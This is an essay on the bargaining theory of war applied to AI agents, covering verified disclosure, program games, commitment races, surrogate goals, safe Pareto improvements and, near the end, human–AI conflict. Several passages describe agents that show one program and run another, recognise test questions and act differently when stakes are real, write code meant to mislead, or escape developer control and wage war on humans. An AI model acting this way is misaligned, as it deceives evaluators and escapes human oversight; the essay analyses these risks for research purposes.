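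Suppose B's chance of winning a war is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and A considers these equally likely. A settlement will give B a share equal to A's estimate of that chance. If B says nothing and A infers nothing from the silence, B gets 0.4. B therefore proves its chance if it is 0.6. A now knows that a silent B has a chance of either 0.2 or 0.4 and lowers its estimate to 0.3, so B also proves its chance if it is 0.4. B has no reason to speak only if its chance is 0.2, so A can infer from silence that the chance is 0.2.

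This works only if strong types gain by being known. In Fearon's model they may not, because A makes a single demand. In the earlier example, a resolute B that proved its resolve would face a demand of 0.55 and keep 0.45, which is what it could expect from fighting. Even a slight disadvantage from disclosing would therefore keep it silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies similar cases, in which a party that learns everything about the other offers it no more than the minimum it would accept. In those cases, a party can even be worse off for being able to disclose evidence.

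Unraveling can also fail if A does not know whether B can prove anything, since B might then be silent because it lacks proof rather than because it is weak. The proof may also reveal something A could use against B, which is an especially serious problem in a conflict.

### Revealing strength without exposing a weakness

In the 2022 taxonomy, Clifton describes a country with two pieces of private information. One is its military strength, θ, which gives it a probability p(θ) of winning a war. The other, v, is information about a secret military technology that its rival could use to harm it. If the country could prove θ alone, the unraveling argument would apply. But inspectors who measure the army may also see the technology.

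Di Giovanni and Clifton illustrate v with a country that has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain by attacking the weak point but lose more by attacking the other place, so it does not attack while it has to guess. After an inspection, the rival would know where to attack.

A numerical example shows how this leads to war. Suppose B has a 0.6 chance of winning if it is strong and a 0.2 chance if it is weak, and A believes that B is weak with probability 0.8. War costs each side 0.1. A can offer B a share of 0.5, which B accepts whether it is strong or weak, leaving A with 0.5. If A offers only 0.1, a weak B accepts and leaves A with 0.9, while a strong B fights and leaves A with an expected 0.3. The low offer is worth 0.78 to A on average, so A makes it even though it leads to war if B is strong.

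Suppose an inspection would lead to a settlement that gives B a share of p(θ), but A could then use what it learned about v to do damage worth 0.2 to B:

| What a strong B does | B can expect | A can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent and fights | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Reveals θ and v unconditionally | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.4, plus any gain from using v |
| Reveals θ and v only after A has bound itself not to use v | 0.6 | 0.4 |

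A strong B would rather fight than submit to an unconditional inspection. The last row shows conditional disclosure, where one side reveals private information only if the other has bound itself to a stated use of it. This leaves both sides better off than war.

### What the disclosure theorem guarantees

Di Giovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for agents that can make such arrangements. It rests on several assumptions:

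- The players share a common prior about each other's private information.
- Each player can prove its private information to another player or keep all of it hidden.
- Each player's device decides both what to disclose and how to act, and can make both depend on the other players' devices.
- The devices really do control what the players disclose and do, and all of them can act on the same trustworthy random signal.

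Under these assumptions, a feasible outcome is an equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as it could expect, given its private information, when the others do their best to punish it. A player who submits a different device faces that punishment, and the other devices disclose nothing to it.

Verified disclosure also removes the obstacle that Fey and Ramsay identified, that a weak side can always claim to be strong. In the earlier example of strong and weak armies, war cost each side 0.1 and no procedure could guarantee peace. With proof of strength, equal armies could split the stake evenly, and a strong army could take 0.8 of it when facing a weak one. A strong side would then expect 0.65 from the settlement and 0.55 from war, and a weak side would expect 0.35 from the settlement and 0.25 from war.

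The theorem guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists, but the players may not reach it. If each side expects the other to fight regardless, neither can do better than to fight. There are also usually many efficient equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the players will choose. In the example with θ and v, A would get 0.72 on average if every B received a share of p(θ), less than the 0.78 A expects from its low offer. Other terms would be better for both sides than that offer. For instance, if a strong B received 0.52 and a weak B 0.12, A would get 0.8 on average.

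Di Giovanni and Clifton also designed a program that carries out conditional disclosure by simulation. Like Oesterheld's program, it sometimes cooperates outright, which a cheater can exploit. If it cooperates outright 1 percent of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

A rival shown this program may be able to read v in the code. To prevent this, Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping strategy and secrets in separate modules and showing only the strategy. Alternatively, each agent could place a copy of itself in the same sealed box, where the copies examine each other and report only what both have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

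Cryptography also lets someone commit to a set of rules without revealing them, as *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing why, then show that each outcome follows from those rules.

### Pressure, skill and computational limits

All these results describe agents that already have reliable devices. Early AI systems may not have them, since a system that stopped to develop them could fall behind its rivals. Clifton adds that early systems may be unable to examine a rival's inner workings, or to study their own reasoning closely enough to foresee a conflict.

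More intelligence might not make it easier for AI systems to learn each other's willingness to fight, because more capable agents are also harder to inspect. Clifton imagines civilizations of AGIs whose willingness to fight depends on too many factors to summarize. A rival might be able to learn it only by running computationally intensive simulations of what a civilization would do in many hypothetical situations. The rival would also have to check that it was simulating the real civilization and not a peaceful imitation.

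Similar limits appear even in very small programs. Whether DupocBot cooperates with certain opponents depends on whether it can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search for a proof will fail. Duclaux and colleagues trace these cases to an open problem in logic about how long such proofs must be.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects on more practical grounds that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which their owners may be unwilling or unable to do. Di Giovanni and Clifton add that separate developers may build devices that cannot verify one another. In a neural network, a commitment may be implicit in the weights, and agents with different training may not recognize each other's commitments unless their developers plan for it.

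### The gap between inspected code and action

An agent can also show its rival one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues considered the case where each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes a different action. They proved that if the players do not randomize over programs, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game without transparency. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect.

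Testing an agent's behavior does not close this gap, because an agent that knows or can recognize the test questions can answer them peacefully and act differently when the stakes are real. *AgentDID* (2026), for example, proposes that AI agents set each other probe tasks to check their current state. Such tasks may reveal that an agent is broken or out of date, but they are weak evidence of how it would behave in a conflict.

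Partial transparency can also help. Duclaux and colleagues ran a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight known programs, each of which received a signal about which program it faced. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. One set of programs cooperated if the signal made it at least 80 percent likely that the opponent was one they would cooperate with. When the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty, both players defected in every equilibrium. At 48 percent, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

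The exact threshold means little outside this experiment, because a real rival could submit a program that nobody had seen before. But the sudden jump suggests that gradual improvements in inspection could bring no benefit for a long time and then a large one.

### Why slightly better commitments could mean more threats

Partial progress on commitment could even do harm. In the earlier extortion example, the target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out, while the threatener gains 5 if the target gives in and loses 2 if it carries out the threat. Suppose the threatener's commitment holds only some of the time, and when it fails, the threatener backs down and loses nothing. Suppose also that 30 percent of targets always refuse, the rest choose the option with the lower expected loss, and the threatener cannot tell the two kinds apart.

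| How often the commitment holds | Targets who compare losses | Threatener expects from a threat | How often a threat ends in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Refuse, since 4 is less than 5 | −0.8 | Never, because it makes no threats |
| 60% | Give in, since 5 is less than 6 | 3.14 | 18% |
| 100% | Give in | 2.9 | 30% |

At 40 percent credibility, nobody makes threats because they aren't worthwhile. At 60 percent, threateners gain a lot from them and carry out almost one in five. This is one way Clifton's worry about small improvements in credibility could come true.

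If the threatener could also read its targets perfectly, it would threaten only those who would give in, and it would never have to carry out a threat. This would eliminate the waste of executed threats, but extortion would continue unless every target made a visible and binding commitment to refuse.

### How close present systems come

Language models can already read and write programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the experimenters hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but predicting how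 a short program treats a harmless opponent is much easier than predicting how a rival will treat you when it can read your code too.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds, and let the agents revise their programs after each round. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round, and later the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds. Agents told to use deception sometimes wrote code whose main purpose was to mislead its reader, so an agent can read a rival's code and still misunderstand it.

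Glass had players describe their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. In each encounter, one player, the dictator, read the other's strategy and either split a sum of money or kept all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out what each dictator's strategy implied. The most successful of the nine strategies was to share with exactly those players who would share in return. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. A change of wording need not break cooperation, as it would if strategies had to match exactly, but the model can misread a strategy.

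Both experiments assume that an agent will act as it has shown it will. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the same programs that the players had shown each other, and in Glass's game the language model applied each strategy as written. A language model that acts on its own behalf is not guaranteed to follow the strategy it has shown.

Outsiders find it hard to confirm even which model they are dealing with. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined ways to detect a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Software that analyzed only the models' text did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its compressed version. A dishonest provider could also recognize test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware more promising because a chip can certify which software it is running, but the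 provider has to agree to use it.

*CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing tests may also raise false alarms, mistaking a provider's honest change of deployment settings for a model substitution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for agents to renew their credentials whenever the underlying model changes materially. Current practice is much weaker. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the "agent cards" that AI agents use to introduce themselves contain only what their operators choose to declare, and no third party vouches for the model's origin, training or behavior.

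None of these checks would reveal an agent's goals. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines a model's identity by its family and size, so a peaceful model and a version retrained to be aggressive could count as the same model. Clifton asks how hard it would be for an agent to prove how much it values conflict relative to peace, assuming the agent has an explicit function stating its values. Language models have no such function for a rival to read.

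Progress on commitments has been faster, partly because an agent's actions are easier to check than its intentions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) places an agent inside a secure program called the Airlock, which blocks any use of a tool unless the agent supplies a valid mathematical proof that the action respects a contract. In the paper's example, a travel agent's AI can spend at most €2,000 of a family's money and can send a passport only to the consulate. The family does not have to inspect the agent, because these limits hold even if it is hostile, as long as the Airlock and its descriptions of the tools are sound.

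Ciliberto and colleagues have so far developed this method for one agent under one contract. It also requires that the agent have no way to affect the world except through the Airlock. Two companies could accept this condition for their purchasing agents, but an AI system that controlled its own factories or weapons could act outside the Airlock, and its promise not to would raise Fearon's commitment problem again.

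## Incompatible commitments, the cause Fearon set aside

Two sides that can make perfectly reliable commitments may still fight if each has committed itself to demanding more than the other will give. In a 2022 taxonomy, Clifton calls this miscoordination and treats it as one of the main causes of conflict. Fearon dismissed coordination failure in a single paragraph, saying it was "farfetched" to think that two states would fail to reach the efficient outcome "if coordination were really the only problem".

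Fearon later suggested to Powell, in private correspondence, that coordination problems might also explain war. Powell answered in a footnote that some games have several equilibria, including some in which the players fight even though peaceful equilibria would be better for both. But without a convincing theory of why players would end up in a bad equilibrium, he wrote, such games offer "at best a weak resolution" of the puzzle.

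### Stag Hunt and Chicken

Fearon was thinking of the Stag Hunt, in which both states like peace best and so want the same equilibrium. Talking should be enough, because a state that expects peace has no reason to attack, so each can believe the other's promise of peace. Fearon cites an earlier paper in which Powell argued that rational adversaries do not attack out of fear that the other side is equally afraid, as the economist Thomas Schelling had suggested they might.

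Clifton largely agrees about the Stag Hunt, and leaves such cases out of the main list of causes as unlikely. Clifton's argument is about games like Chicken, where the two sides want different equilibria:

- There are several efficient settlements, and the two sides rank them differently.
- A side that visibly binds itself to its favorite settlement can often get it, because the other side then does best by giving way.
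- Each side must sometimes choose its commitment without knowing what the other has chosen.
- Even a rational agent may have wrong beliefs about the other side.

Two rational agents can therefore commit to incompatible demands. Talking helps less here than in the Stag Hunt, because each driver in a game of Chicken would claim to be going straight, whatever they intended.

Fearon and Clifton can both be right, since they are describing different games. But the bargaining range is more like Chicken. Every settlement in it is efficient, but A prefers those at one end and B prefers those at the other. Fearon's model avoids the problem of incompatible commitments by letting only A make demands.

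### How often the drivers crash

Clifton's 2020 agenda gives each driver in Chicken these payoffs:

| | The other swerves | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Dare | 1 | −10 |

If the other driver dares with probability r, swerving is worth −r on average and daring is worth (1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r. The two are equal when r is 0.1. So the game has a third equilibrium, in which each driver dares one time in ten, besides the two in which one dares and the other swerves. In the third, they crash one time in a hundred and each can expect −0.1. If they tossed a fair coin to decide who swerves, each could expect 0.

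This partly answers Powell's objection. Both hunters in the Stag Hunt prefer the good equilibrium to the bad one, but in Chicken, the driver who swerves in a peaceful equilibrium gets −1, which is worse than the −0.1 he can expect in the equilibrium with a small risk of a crash. Unless the drivers can agree on something like a coin toss, one of them would rather accept that risk than always swerve.

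The drivers crash only one time in a hundred if each knows how often the other dares. If each instead thinks the other dares only 5 percent of the time, daring seems to be worth 0.45 and swerving −0.05, so both dare and crash every time.

### Why both sides may make narrow demands

The same thing can happen in the $100 game, where war is worth $30 to each player. Suppose each player must bind itself to a rule before meeting the other. Under the wide rule, a player accepts any share of at least $40. Under the narrow rule, it accepts only $60 or more. Two players with the wide rule split the money evenly. If only one player has the narrow rule, that player gets $60 and the other gets $40. If both have the narrow rule, they go to war and each ends up with the equivalent of $30.

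Let q be the probability that the other player has chosen the narrow rule. The narrow rule is worth 60(1 − q) + 30q, or 60 − 30q, and the wide rule is worth 50(1 − q) + 40q, or 50 − 10q. The narrow rule is better whenever q is less than 0.5. If each player thinks the other is 40 percent likely to choose the narrow rule, it is worth $48 and the wide rule $46. Both then choose the narrow rule, go to war and get an expected $30 each, even though they agree about each other's strength and costs and their commitments are completely reliable.

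A more destructive war would make the players more careful, but it would not remove the danger. If war left each of them with nothing, the narrow rule would still be better whenever q was below 0.2. Two players who were each fairly sure that the other would be reasonable could therefore still end up in a war that left both with nothing.

Being able to read each other's programs does not solve this problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows this with two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. One assistant's owner prefers the first slot and the other's prefers the second, but both would rather meet at their less preferred time than not at all. Each owner submits a program that can read the other's. Each thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives way if its counterpart insists, so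 both submit programs that always insist on their own slot, and no meeting takes place. The programs are themselves the commitments, so by the time they can read each other, it is too late for the owners to choose different ones.

Trying to find out what the other side has done before committing may not prevent incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), points out that there may be a delay between making a commitment and the other side verifying it. Two AIs could each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either sees what the other has done. Transparency can also make commitments more tempting. Clifton notes that a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it, though a country that monitors its rival closely may discover a doomsday device while the rival is still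 building it.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes the pressure on each agent to bind itself before the others do. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose actions entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent makes threats when it expects them to work. It also gives in to credible threats, however unfairly they arose, unless it has enough reason to worry about its reputation. An agent can therefore gain a great deal by committing itself before its rivals do. A commitment counts as earlier if a rival learns of it before choosing its own, whatever their order in clock time.

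All the agents would benefit if everyone thought longer before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows least about the world and the others. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they fight an all-out war.

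Both solutions are well-known rules for dividing something fairly. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide, get nothing if they fail to agree, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about $67 and B about $33, which is two-thirds of each side's maximum. If A insists on $67 and B insists on $50, they cannot agree, even though each demand is fair under one of these rules.

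One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do so. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people cannot bind themselves for life by changing a few lines of code, that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against, and that people do make such threats where no government can stop them. He is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

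A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligence could resist the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported "a potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might keep a small conflict between two sides' commitments from becoming a disaster. That might help two players who each demanded $52 of the $100, but not two who each demanded nearly all of it.

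### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents whose developers have different ideas of fairness can also make incompatible demands, even if the agents aren't trying to get ahead of each other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two players choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing.

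Choosing Bach gives the larger total payoff, choosing Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, and tossing a coin between them maximizes the product of the players' expected payoffs. These three principles are all impartial, but they lead to different choices. If the payoffs were instead 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial principle would lead to the coin toss.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with learning methods designed to produce cooperation. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained separately usually still cooperated when they met. In games like the concert example, they did slightly worse together when they followed the same principle of fairness and much worse when they followed different ones. In one of these games, agents sometimes mistook a partner's different principle of fairness for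 cheating and punished it.

To reduce these failures, the researchers built agents that accept several principles and can switch when a partner seems to be following a different one. In the repeated concert game, these agents then failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable principle in common. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit, because it will follow whatever principle a stubborn agent insists on. Each developer therefore has a reason to let its agent accept only the principles that favor it, just as each player in the $100 game may choose the narrow rule.

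These were simple games in which the agents knew each other's payoffs and the researchers supplied the list of principles. Agents in a real dispute might disagree about the payoffs too.

### Committing to a split or a procedure

One possible remedy is to commit to something more reasonable than total victory. The forum version of Clifton's agenda, which the Effective Altruism Foundation published in 2019, describes two agents that can each threaten the other to make it give up a prize. Each could instead commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. If both commit to the same split, neither carries out its threat.

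Whether this is better for an agent depends on what it would otherwise expect. The agenda suggests using the equilibrium in which both sides randomize as the baseline. In the Chicken game above, that equilibrium is worth −0.1 to each driver, so both should accept a coin toss worth 0. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that the drivers may have other expectations. A driver who expects to dare while the other swerves expects a payoff of 1 and will refuse the coin toss. A driver who doesn't expect this still has a reason to claim that it does.

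The agenda concedes that its proposal is brittle, because it would fail if the agents chose different bargaining solutions or if their estimates of the payoffs differed slightly. The agents could instead commit to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns making offers, which would be less likely to fail over small disagreements. But they would still have to agree on the procedure, and a procedure can favor one side, for example by letting it make the first offer.

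Clifton's 2022 taxonomy suggests adding further layers of bargaining, so that agents whose first commitments prove incompatible move to a second bargaining process, and to a third if that fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises an objection in a footnote to the forum version of its 2026 agenda. If a rival knows that an agent will revise its demand after a clash, the rival can safely demand more, so the agent may prefer a commitment it cannot revise.

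The $100 game shows how this could happen. Suppose a clash between two narrow rules leads to a second round and an even split, instead of war. Against a wide rule, a narrow rule now gets $60 and a wide rule gets $50. Against a narrow rule, they get $50 and $40. Both players therefore choose the narrow rule, and the outcome depends only on the second round. If one player can then bind itself never to take part in a second round, the other must give way or fight.

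### Surrogate goals

Baumann's surrogate goals could make failed bargaining less harmful by drawing threats away from what an agent really values. For example, the agent might respond to a threat to simulate clouds as it would to a threat against its real goals. If the surrogate is slightly easier to threaten, a rational threatener will target it.

In the earlier extortion example, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5 if the target gives in. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose the target refuses 30 percent of the time. Its average loss per threat is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5. If the target has a surrogate goal, and the threatener loses only 1.9 by carrying out a threat against that goal, the target's average loss falls to 3.5. The threatener's average gain rises slightly, from 2.9 to 2.93, so both are better off. But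 the target still loses 5 whenever it gives in, because the surrogate goal only reduces the damage from threats that fail.

The agent must convince threateners that it will act on the surrogate goal. It must also give in about as often as before, since threateners might otherwise go back to threatening what it really values. The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda adds that the agent might want to protect its surrogate goal with a second one, and then a third. Each would have to be a little more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away much more than it had planned.

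DiGiovanni argues that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If the agent sets its demands first, knowing that threateners will later target something it does not care about, it can demand too much at no risk to itself.

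### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that is certain to leave none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, using the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert.

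Each country can demand the desert or give it up, and can do either with or without an army. An army always helps, so both would normally raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight. Neither parliament knows how best to play this game, so each lets a commission of experts decide. The parliaments can agree on new instructions that forbid both commissions to raise an army but require them to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The new instructions apply only if both parliaments give them.

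The commissions now face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should play the new game as they would have played the original. If one country would have given up the desert, it still does. If the countries would have gone to war, their unarmed leaders make conflicting demands and nobody dies. The parliaments do not have to agree on a fair division or predict what their commissions will do.

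The same change would help in Chicken. Suppose the drivers' representatives still act as if a crash had a payoff of −10, but its real payoff is now 0, the same as when both drivers swerve. If each representative dares one time in ten, the average payoff rises from −0.1 to 0. If both always dare, it rises from −10 to 0.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another and play games with the same structure in the same way. The representatives must also follow their unusual instructions even though everyone knows the clash is harmless. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore looks for improvements that rely only on commitments others can verify afterward.

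Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend one such method, in which the players first choose symbolic moves, for example by writing them on paper. Binding agreements then turn each pair of moves into real actions and payments. In one version of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash. If one player dares and the other swerves, the daring player gets 5 and the swerving player gets 1. One player can also concede, which gives the other player 8, but it never does so because swerving is always better for it. If the players agree to use this option and share the gains, they can reduce each player's loss from a crash to 2 and raise the swerving player's payoff to 3, while keeping the strategic structure the same. In computer experiments with randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements considerably more common.

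### Whether each side would agree

There may be many safe improvements, and the two sides may prefer different ones. In an example from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024), A will replace a war only with a lottery that matches A's odds of winning it, while B insists on a lottery with even odds. Choosing between the lotteries is the original bargaining problem in a different form. Each side may also worry that offering a gentler alternative to conflict will lead the other to demand more.

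DiGiovanni and colleagues address both problems with programs that renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides acted on their original demands. If the result would be wasteful, each announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead. They choose an outcome in both sets, or go back to their original demands if there is none.

The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to use a program of this kind that guarantees both sides at least the worst payoff they could each get in any efficient outcome. A side can accept this fallback without rewarding a stubborn rival, because the rival gets no more than it would have by giving way completely. Yudkowsky's proposal about agents with different standards of fairness offered the same guarantee if everyone adopted it, but Macé and colleagues say he did not prove that each agent would choose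 to adopt it.

In the game of Chicken above, the guaranteed minimum is −1, which is much better than a crash at −10. But the guarantee does not prevent war in the $100 game. Giving all the money to one player is efficient, so the guaranteed minimum is $0, which is less than the $30 that war is worth to each player. The result protects against disasters worse than surrender, such as mutual annihilation, but not against ordinary wars.

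Even that protection depends on the fallback not making the sides more aggressive. If both drivers know that each loses only 1 in a crash, daring is never worse than swerving and is sometimes better. If both then always dare, each gets −1, much worse than the −0.1 they could expect when they randomized. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that neither side expects the other to bargain harder because of the fallback. DiGiovanni acknowledges in a 2026 agenda that their published program offers the fallback too freely and so invites exploitation.

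A better program might offer the fallback only to a rival whose demands are no higher than they would have been without the fallback. It would then have to verify what the rival would have demanded in that case, which never arose. It is also unclear which demands to compare. DiGiovanni describes an agent that demands 60 percent whether or not its rival agrees to a safe improvement, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known beforehand that the rival would refuse. The hope of agreement raises this agent's demand before the rival chooses.

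The proof also assumes that the two sides commit independently, so neither can influence the other by announcing its commitment first. This leaves out the main feature of a commitment race. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the core argument does not need this assumption, but that researchers still have to check this carefully.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a reasonable precaution, but if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He wants to test whether current models make or recommend such commitments. His informal impression is that they mostly reason poorly about safe improvements, even when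 researchers give them a lot of background.

### Another cause, or a missing assumption

Clifton distinguishes conflicts that can happen in equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy, from conflicts that cannot. Private information and commitment problems can cause the first kind. In the earlier example of private information, A does not know whether B is resolute or reluctant, but it knows how either type of B would respond to any demand. Clifton counts miscoordination as the second kind because the agents are mistaken about each other's strategies.

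Miscoordination is a different problem from private information, even though an agent that has secretly bound itself to demand $60 resembles a resolute B. A resolute B is determined because it would lose little by fighting, and if it could prove this to A, the two could find a settlement. An agent in a commitment race makes itself determined in order to win the bargaining. If two such agents have bound themselves to incompatible demands, no settlement is left, even if they can prove their commitments to each other.

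Fearon's list could include the small risk of a crash when both drivers randomize, because that risk arises in equilibrium. The more dangerous cases raise doubts about the question he asked, because his models assume that, apart from private information, each side correctly anticipates what the other will do. This simplification is reasonable for governments that negotiate for months and can usually back down from a demand with some political damage, but much less so for AI systems that may bind themselves permanently before they know whom they will face.

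## War between humans and AI systems

Two AI systems might avoid a war by reading each other's code, but humans and AI systems may be unable to inspect each other this way. A human government has no code to read, and people understand little of what an AI's weights mean even when they have a complete copy. Developers can copy a system in their possession and test it thousands of times, while the system has no comparable way to check what they intend. Developers may lose this advantage if the system escapes their control.

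### Why different goals need not lead to war

In an online exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett drew on Fearon's paper to dispute an assumption in much writing about AI risk, that an AI whose goals conflict with humanity's would try to seize power. Barnett argued that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, largely regardless of their values. Economists routinely model strangers, firms and countries as if they cared nothing for one another, and these models rarely predict war as the norm.

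Barnett finds that most people expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary humans even after becoming much more powerful. People who expect AIs to behave differently tend to say that the engineered humans would share our values. But the models explain peace by what each side would lose in war and gain from trade, without assuming shared values.

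Fearon's formula supports Barnett here, since it has no term for how similar the two sides' goals are. Goals still matter indirectly, because costs in the model are relative to the value of the stake. An AI that wanted every available resource for one project might consider the damage from a war small compared with the stake. The bargaining range would then be narrow, though not empty.

Dai replied that economists are still confused about war. The simplest model predicts that rational agents will settle, and scholars who add more realistic elements don't agree on which of these elements explain actual wars. Dai thought people should know this literature but saw no strong reason for them to defer to it over their own judgment. Many models that depart from the simplest one predict war, so war might even be the default in some sense.

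Human error is one such departure. Suppose the AI side thinks it has a 99 percent chance of winning, and humans think they have an even chance. Their estimates add up to 149 percent, so a settlement exists only if the two sides' combined costs of war would exceed 49 percent of the stake.

Barnett accepted that such a war was plausible, but not that it was the default outcome. He argued that humans are already irrational, yet most of them are not in a war zone at any given time, and that it is unclear why replacing one irrational side with a rational one would make war more likely. Dai answered that people have much more experience of wars with other people than of wars with AI systems, so their beliefs about who would win a war between humans are more accurate.

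Dai was more worried about what would happen after a settlement. Humans would need assurance that the AI side would not take everything once it had grown stronger. Even if AIs devised a mechanism that worked, humans might be unable to tell it from a trick. Dai expected that humans who agreed to peace would probably lose their property before long, all at once or gradually through fraud, persuasion, blackmail and theft. These humans would consume much and produce little, and societies have often dispossessed or killed classes like that, as happened to landlords after communist takeovers.

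Barnett is right that conflicting goals are not enough to explain a war. But Fearon's basic model cannot show that war is unlikely, because it leaves out the causes of war. The fact that most human disputes end peacefully is better evidence for Barnett's view, though Dai's replies give reasons to doubt that the same would be true of disputes involving AIs.

### Disagreement about who would win

The exchange partly inspired Goldstein's (2025) *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, which applies the bargaining model in detail. It considers AGIs that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would no more need to bargain with humans than humans need to bargain with ants. The AIs could fight without a government, for example by starting a civil war inside a weak state.

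In this version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the stake and the winner takes the rest. If A wins with probability p, A can expect p(1 − d) from war and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). A's share in a settlement can therefore be anything from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and d = 0.2, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. (Goldstein's preprint gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what B expects from war. In this example both ends would then be 0.4.)

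Goldstein expects it to be unusually hard to estimate who would win. No human has fought a war against AI systems, and scores on multiple-choice tests cannot be converted into odds of victory. Biological weapons may have no effect on an AI, and the two sides might fight over networks and information instead of land. AI systems also learn strategies that their developers did not write, and may behave unexpectedly in new situations.

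Uncertainty alone does not rule out a settlement, because both sides may be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may analyze the same data differently. Each side may bluff, and bluffing may work better when nobody can measure AI abilities well. Human leaders may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put their chance of victory at 100%.

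Of these, only bluffing depends on private information in Fearon's sense. An AI could prove everything it knew about its own strength and still fail to persuade leaders who did not believe software could fight.

### Bargaining over off-switches and self-improvement

Goldstein's second cause of war is a shift in power, which can lead a declining side to attack before it loses more power. AI systems tend to improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but some abilities appear suddenly. AIs that improve other AIs could speed up this progress. Goldstein considers sudden jumps especially dangerous, citing a 1996 paper in which Fearon argued that rational states can often handle gradual shifts in power by bargaining.

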